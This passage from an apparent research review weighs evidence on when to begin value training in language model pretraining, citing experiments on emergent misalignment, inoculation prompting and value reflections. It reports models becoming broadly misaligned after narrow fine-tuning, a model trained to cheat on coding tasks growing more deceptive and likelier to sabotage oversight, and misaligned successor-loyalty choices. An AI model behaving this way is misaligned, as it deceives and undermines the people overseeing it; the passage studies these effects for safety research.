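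This order has exceptions. With medical data, broad misalignment appeared after only 39% of training progress. In two of the 13 insecure-code runs that made models less truthful, the decline began within the first 6% of the model's coding progress. Schreiber and Goldstein call this pattern "Generalize-First" and the more common one "Solve-Then-Generalize".

Some of the delay may come from the way the studies measure it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe medical or sports advice, varying the length of training and other settings. In each pair of subjects, the rates of bad answers inside and outside the training subject followed roughly the same line:

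Φ⁻¹(outside) = α + β Φ⁻¹(inside)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. If α is −1.5 and β is 0.6, the outside rate is only 7% when the inside rate is 50%, 23% when it is 90%, and 46% when it is 99%. When the inside rate reaches 90%, the narrow behaviour is within a tenth of its final rate of 99%, but the broad one is only halfway to its final rate of 46%. A small test would therefore detect the broad behaviour late, even though the two grow together.

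The internal change may also come before the visible one. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, although their tests found no misaligned answers at that level. But they varied the mixture, not the number of training steps. Measuring the feature and both behaviours at closely spaced checkpoints would show whether a broad change begins inside the model while only the narrow behaviour is visible.

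### Keeping the change narrow

Fine-tuning only the last few layers can reduce the spread. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, the slope β from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The choice of layers made little difference for sycophancy, which spread almost completely either way. Ordinary regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, mostly left the slope unchanged, so it reduced the spread mainly by weakening the narrow behaviour.

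Fine-tuning can also have effects of intermediate breadth. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks and found no broad misalignment, but the model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) kept the change narrow by putting an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removing it for testing. In GPT-4.1, this nearly eliminated broad misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour. Their explanation is that the instruction already makes bad answers likely, so training does less to change the model's general character. In Kaczér and colleagues' small model, the method only halved the broad misalignment from medical data.

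Even Tan and colleagues' models showed broad misbehaviour under some system prompts, including "You write insecure code", which had not appeared in training and doesn't ask for anything harmful outside programming. A model that seems to have learned only the narrow behaviour may therefore have learned the broad one too, but show it only in certain contexts.

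## Should value training start early?

Developers should probably start value training before pretraining ends, but there is little evidence that they need to start at the beginning. Three studies have compared start times. In one, training on values throughout pretraining clearly beat training on them only near the end. In another, a small amount of value training data added late worked almost as well as ten times as much spread over the whole run. In the third, the best start time depended on how the researchers used the model afterwards. None of the studies tested whether the effects of early value training last after it stops, or whether the models learned broad value distinctions before narrow ones.

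### The case for an early start

Language models usually get most of their abilities in pretraining and an explicit set of values afterwards. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, argue that this order is a historical accident and leaves values shallow and easy to remove. They propose rewriting the pretraining text as the experiences of a single narrator who reads books, talks to teachers and reflects on what happens. The model would train first on simple definitions of honesty, then on historical cases of corruption, then on hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. They expect this to make a model's values hard to separate from its knowledge and skills. *Position Paper* (2025) similarly proposes that artificial agents learn values in stages, as children do, at a level that suits their current abilities.

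Some advocates of early value training add that early moral concepts would help a model learn from everything it reads later. For example, a model that already has a concept of betrayal could learn about loyalty from a novel when it might otherwise learn only the plot.

These are proposals, not experiments. The argument for teaching broad values first has three premises: broad value distinctions form early, finer ones build on them, and distinctions that form early persist.

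The best-supported claim is that models form value-related concepts early. OLMo-2 1B could separate moral words from neutral ones after about 2 billion tokens, roughly 0.1% of its training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for personality traits also appear very early and persist through post-training, and it recommends intervening in the earliest stages of pretraining. But a direction may persist only because later text keeps it useful, so its persistence in an ordinary training run doesn't show that it would survive a change in the data.

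The evidence is weakest for the claim that finer distinctions build on broad ones. The experiments on image classifiers do not settle whether this is true, and no comparable experiment exists for moral concepts.

Whether early structure lasts seems to depend on what comes later. In the four-item network, suppose the canary–salmon mode is fully learned, and new data then give both animals the same properties. The mode's target strength drops to zero, and its growth equation becomes

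da/dt = −2a²

The mode loses half its strength in 0.5 units of time and nine tenths in 4.5. If the new data instead leave out the animals and repeat what the network has already learned about the plants, the mode doesn't change. How long ago the network learned the mode doesn't affect either result.

A late start also barely slows this network's learning. If it trains on two identical animals for the first 10 units of time and is only then taught that canaries fly and salmon swim, the new mode takes 2.39 units to reach half strength, compared with 2.30 when the distinction is there from the beginning. A late start can do more harm in networks with competing pathways, as the experiments on critical periods show, so this calculation doesn't settle the question for language models.

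An experiment on compassion for animals fits the idea that later data matter most. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learned this value in midtraining, a stage near the end of pretraining that uses a smaller, selected dataset. Later training in general helpfulness weakened the value significantly, but it survived training in coding even though the model had learned it late. Other results are mixed. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the effects of midtraining persisted through reinforcement learning in one study but tended to disappear during reasoning training in another.

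### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens each. Their safety data included harmful web pages that another model had rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In some versions, a special tag also marked harmful text. They introduced this data at the start of training, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. They trained a fourth model only on safe text.

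The team generated answers in two ways. Ordinary sampling chose each token from the ten most likely. SafeBeam kept ten possible continuations and dropped the half most likely to lead to the harmful-content tag.

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After training as an assistant | 20% or 60% | 0% |
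| After further training on maths problems | 20% | 0% |
| Against automatically optimised jailbreaks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam probably benefits from an early start because it relies on the tag, and starting early gives the model longer to learn what the tag means. For ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need some general knowledge before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety. They haven't tested either explanation.

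Models that started later also saw less safety data. The model that started at 60% trained on the new mixture for only 240 billion tokens, so it saw about 40% as much safety data as the model that started at 0%. Sam and colleagues reply that the models with more safety data weren't consistently safer, so timing must matter too. But they would see the same result if a moderate amount of safety data worked best. Giving every model the same total amount would distinguish the two explanations.

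The results count against the idea that value training must start early because values can no longer be shaped once a model has learned moral distinctions. In OLMo-2, even the transfer score for moral meaning in context levelled off after about 19 billion tokens, while Sam and colleagues' first delayed start came at 120 billion. If the idea were right, the delayed model should have been less safe than the one that started at 0%, but with ordinary sampling it was generally at least as safe. This comparison assumes that OLMo-2 and Sam and colleagues' models learn at similar speeds, because nobody has measured both the distinctions and the effect of the start time in the same models.

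### A little data near the end

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models learn how to behave from what they read about AI. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion. In one model, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems that chose the safe action in a high-stakes situation. They then asked the models to choose between two actions, such as making a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or to its predecessor's.

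The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the extra documents. On questions the team had written no documents for, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most text about AI, instead of adding documents, lowered the two rates only to 31% and 22%, so adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones.

To test timing, the team took an ordinary model that had finished midtraining and trained it on another billion tokens. About 500 million of these were synthetic, roughly a tenth as many as in the model given synthetic data throughout training. Before post-training, the late data had a larger effect than the data spread throughout. After identical post-training, the misalignment rate was 15.2% with the late data and 13.2% with the data spread throughout. Each version was trained only once, so a difference this small could easily be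 chance.

The results for documents about badly behaved AI are even harder to reconcile with the idea that what a model learns early lasts longest. Including these documents throughout training raised misalignment, measured before post-training, from 45% to 51%. After post-training, however, that model was less misaligned than the ordinary one. The documents' harmful effect survived post-training only when they came late in training.

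The questions were short and offered only two choices, so they measured a tendency rather than behaviour in a realistic task. The good documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### Starting from the first token

The strongest experimental case for an early start comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). Three of the researchers who proposed model raising also worked on this study. The team had a language model add short first-person reflections to about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each reflection, 53 tokens long on average, assessed the preceding text against a written constitution of values. Post-training then taught the assistant to answer in the same voice. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes a similar method of inserting reflections about safety at regular points in the text.

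One version of the model saw the reflections throughout pretraining, another only in midtraining, and a third in both. The first two learned from exactly the same tokens, which removes the difference in quantity that complicates Sam and colleagues' experiment. The table shows the advantage, in percentage points, of seeing the reflections throughout pretraining instead of only in midtraining.

| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
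|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the risky choice in moral dilemmas | About 4 | 19 |
| Hard questions about the constitution | About 7 | 14 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | None (late version equal or slightly better) | None (late version equal or slightly better) |

The dilemma result is the most interesting because the training data did not target dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. The larger models trained with reflections throughout also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest.

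The advantage was fairly durable. It remained when the share of safety examples in post-training varied from 0% to 60%. It also remained after further training on chemistry text, although that training weakened every model's values and raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in one safety example from the original post-training for every 20 chemistry examples prevented most of the damage.

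However, the lower rate of risky choices depended on post-training in the same voice as the reflections. When Minder and colleagues post-trained the model on the same requests with ordinary answers, there was little benefit. Early training may therefore give a model values that later training has to connect to the assistant.

The comparison also doesn't show that the first tokens matter. It tested reflections throughout pretraining against reflections only at the end, so starting 20% of the way through might have worked equally well. The late version packed its reflections into a short stretch while the learning rate was falling, so the two versions also differed in how the reflections were spaced and how much they changed the weights. Each version had only one training run. The larger models saw five times as many tokens as the smaller ones, so it's unclear whether size or data made the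 advantage grow.

Late data nearly sufficed for Tice and colleagues but not here. One possible explanation is that late training is enough for behaviour that the data show directly, while values that have to carry over to new situations need longer and more varied exposure. The good resistance to jailbreaks after late reflections fits this explanation. But the two studies also used different kinds of text, tests and post-training, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

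There is a similar trade-off in teaching models ordinary knowledge. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), mixing 300 million tokens of specialist text on chemistry, music or maths into pretraining reduced the final error by 0.8% to 2.0% compared with saving it for fine-tuning. Smaller collections worked better when introduced later in pretraining, because starting early meant repeating them too often. A small set of carefully written moral texts might also work better if introduced later, but this is untested.

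In all three studies of values, the "early" models kept receiving the value data until the end of pretraining. To test whether early lessons last, researchers would have to give models the same amount of value data in the first, middle or last fifth of pretraining, followed by identical post-training. They could also test whether the broad lessons need to come first by varying whether the data distinguish only right from wrong or also distinguish kinds of wrong.

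### Moral stories and moral statements

The form of the data may matter as well as its timing. Reblitz-Richardson took OLMo-2 1B at step 1,000, when moral words were just becoming readable, and fine-tuned copies of it on three kinds of text. The first was fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen. The second repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" in many variations. The third was text by Darwin, used as a control without moral lessons.

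After 1,000 steps, the moral-word probe's best score was 74% for the model trained on stories and 75% for the models trained on statements and on Darwin. But the model trained on statements was more fragile, meaning that less random noise in its activity made the probe fail. The probe failed at an average noise level of 5.6 for the statements, 7.4 for the stories and 6.9 for Darwin.

As in the earlier noise test, part of that difference arose because the statement model's activity was smaller. After correcting for this and using a more exact measure, Reblitz-Richardson found levels of 1.37 for the statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The difference between stories and statements shrank to about a third of its uncorrected size and may be very small (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.91).

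The stories had no clear advantage over Darwin, so the experiment is better evidence against training on repetitive statements than for training on moral stories. The model had nearly memorised the statements, and repetitive sentences about chemistry might have had the same effect. The experiment also used only one early checkpoint, and repeating it at later ones would show whether a model is especially sensitive to the form of moral training text early in training.

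### Readable before steerable

A model may be able to use a concept long before researchers can control that use. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with emotions in the model CrystalCoder. They briefly trained each checkpoint on dialogue, gave it pairs of contrasting prompts, and found the main direction along which its activity differed between the prompts in each pair. They then added that direction to the activity in ten layers and had ChatGPT rate how angry the answers were.

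Adding the direction for anger had no clear effect until about 68% of the way through training, then the effect rose sharply. Before that, the model could already express anger when prompted. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust took longer and gave weaker results. These emotions are similarly broad, so the differences between them provide little evidence about whether networks learn coarse distinctions first.

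This is a more direct test than Maruyama and Pace's work on harm, because She and colleagues steered each checkpoint with its own direction instead of adding early directions to a finished model. But their method may have missed usable directions. The directions it found for anger resembled noise until about 48% of training, and they used the same size of push at every checkpoint, although the scale of a model's activity can change during training.

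If moral concepts behave the same way, steering a model towards better values early in pretraining would achieve little, even if a probe could already detect the relevant distinction. Changing the training data doesn't require a steerable direction, but no one has tested whether the data have more influence before or after a value becomes steerable.

### Choosing where a concept goes

Researchers can also decide in advance which direction a network will use for a concept. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, did this with small networks that compress colours and then reconstruct them. For examples labelled "red", they added a penalty to the usual error:

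penalty = 1 − z·v

z is the network's activity in its middle layer, scaled to length 1, and v is the chosen direction. The penalty is zero when z and v align. Another penalty keeps the colours from bunching together. Only about 83 of 96,064 training examples had a "red" label, but these were enough to place red where the researchers wanted it.

They could then remove red without searching for it. Subtracting red's direction from the activity raised the error on pure red from 0 to 0.28 and left lime and purple unchanged. Permanently deleting the dimension instead also destroyed cyan, red's opposite on the colour wheel. Adding penalties that kept other colours out of the dimension prevented this. These figures come from models chosen for selectivity from 60 training runs, although the selective effect of subtraction was consistent across the runs.

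Fraser and Wielopolski cite critical periods as one reason to anchor concepts during training rather than look for them afterwards. Their results show that a concept can be anchored during training, but not that it has to be done early. An earlier report on the same approach, *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, found that training on all the colours from the start worked better than gradually introducing more complex ones. This is mild evidence against the simple-to-complex order that advocates propose for values.

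Colour is an easy case because its parts are known and the similarity between colours can be measured. Deciding which passages involve deception is much harder. A follow-up experiment anchored red in a small transformer that completes colour-mixing equations. The model lost almost no accuracy, but the experiment had not yet tested removing red. There is no comparable result for a moral concept in a large language model.

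### What would follow from a coarse-first order?

If researchers found that models separate right from wrong before they separate cruelty from cheating, developers would know when each distinction appears, but not when it becomes hard to change. Finding the best time to start value training would still require experiments that change the data at different points in training.

Developers also wouldn't necessarily need to teach the broad distinction first. If it is already the strongest pattern in the data, the model will probably learn it without extra data, as image classifiers learn superclasses from class labels alone. Extra data might be more useful for distinctions that models learn only weakly from ordinary text, such as the difference between keeping a secret to protect someone and keeping it to exploit them. This idea is supported by the finding that training on narrow labels prepared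 image networks better than training on broad ones, but nobody has compared the two approaches for values.

Teaching the broad distinction too heavily could leave a model with a crude axis from good to bad. The four-item network illustrates the possible effect if all animals gain three more shared properties and all plants gain three others. The canary–salmon mode still reaches half strength at 2.30, so the network learns the fine distinction as quickly as before. But after training, a new fact about the canary spreads to the salmon at a strength of 0.54 instead of 0.37, and to the oak at 0.07 instead of 0.14.

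If the animals stood for different wrongs, a lesson about one would carry over more strongly to the others. This would help when the lesson is to avoid cruelty, but could do harm when narrow training rewards one kind of bad behaviour. How far a lesson spreads depends on the finished network, not on when it learned the broad distinction. No one has tested whether language models respond to extra moral training this way.

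Some models already confuse different kinds of good. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found that moral value influenced models' judgements of grammar and economic value more than it influences people's. Removing the directions associated with morality corrected this. The study doesn't show that early training caused the confusion, but developers could check for it. Anchoring could make the problem worse. If "harm" and "care" lay at opposite ends of one anchored direction, deleting "harm" might damage "care", as deleting red destroyed cyan.

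A single moral probe would reveal little about whether value training should start early. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, an earlier start made safe and harmful text easier for a probe to separate, but with ordinary sampling the models that started later were generally safer. A clean separation can also make a model easier to attack. When Minder and colleagues removed the direction that controls refusals, every model became vulnerable to harmful requests, and the models trained on reflections lost the most resistance. Those that had seen reflections throughout pretraining still did best on the dilemmas.

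Developers who train values early would therefore need to follow several things across checkpoints:

- whether probes can tell one kind of wrong from another
- whether the model's choices change when researchers alter the corresponding activity
- how far a small amount of narrow fine-tuning spreads to unrelated behaviour

No study has yet combined these measurements with different start times. *Formal Raising* (2026) objects that model raising doesn't explain how anyone could inspect the values it conveys. The measurements would only partly answer this objection, because they can show whether a model distinguishes cruelty from cheating, but not whether it has learned every value its developers intended.

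An early start also makes mistakes harder to correct. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to choose values before training begins, and that the model might not adapt easily to other purposes. If values learned early do last, badly chosen ones will last too. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) warns that the same techniques can instil undesirable values, and calls for audits of pretraining data and disclosure of such interventions. Late training is easier to revise. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours of computing on advanced chips to train each full model, whereas their late intervention could start from a finished model and used only a billion more tokens.
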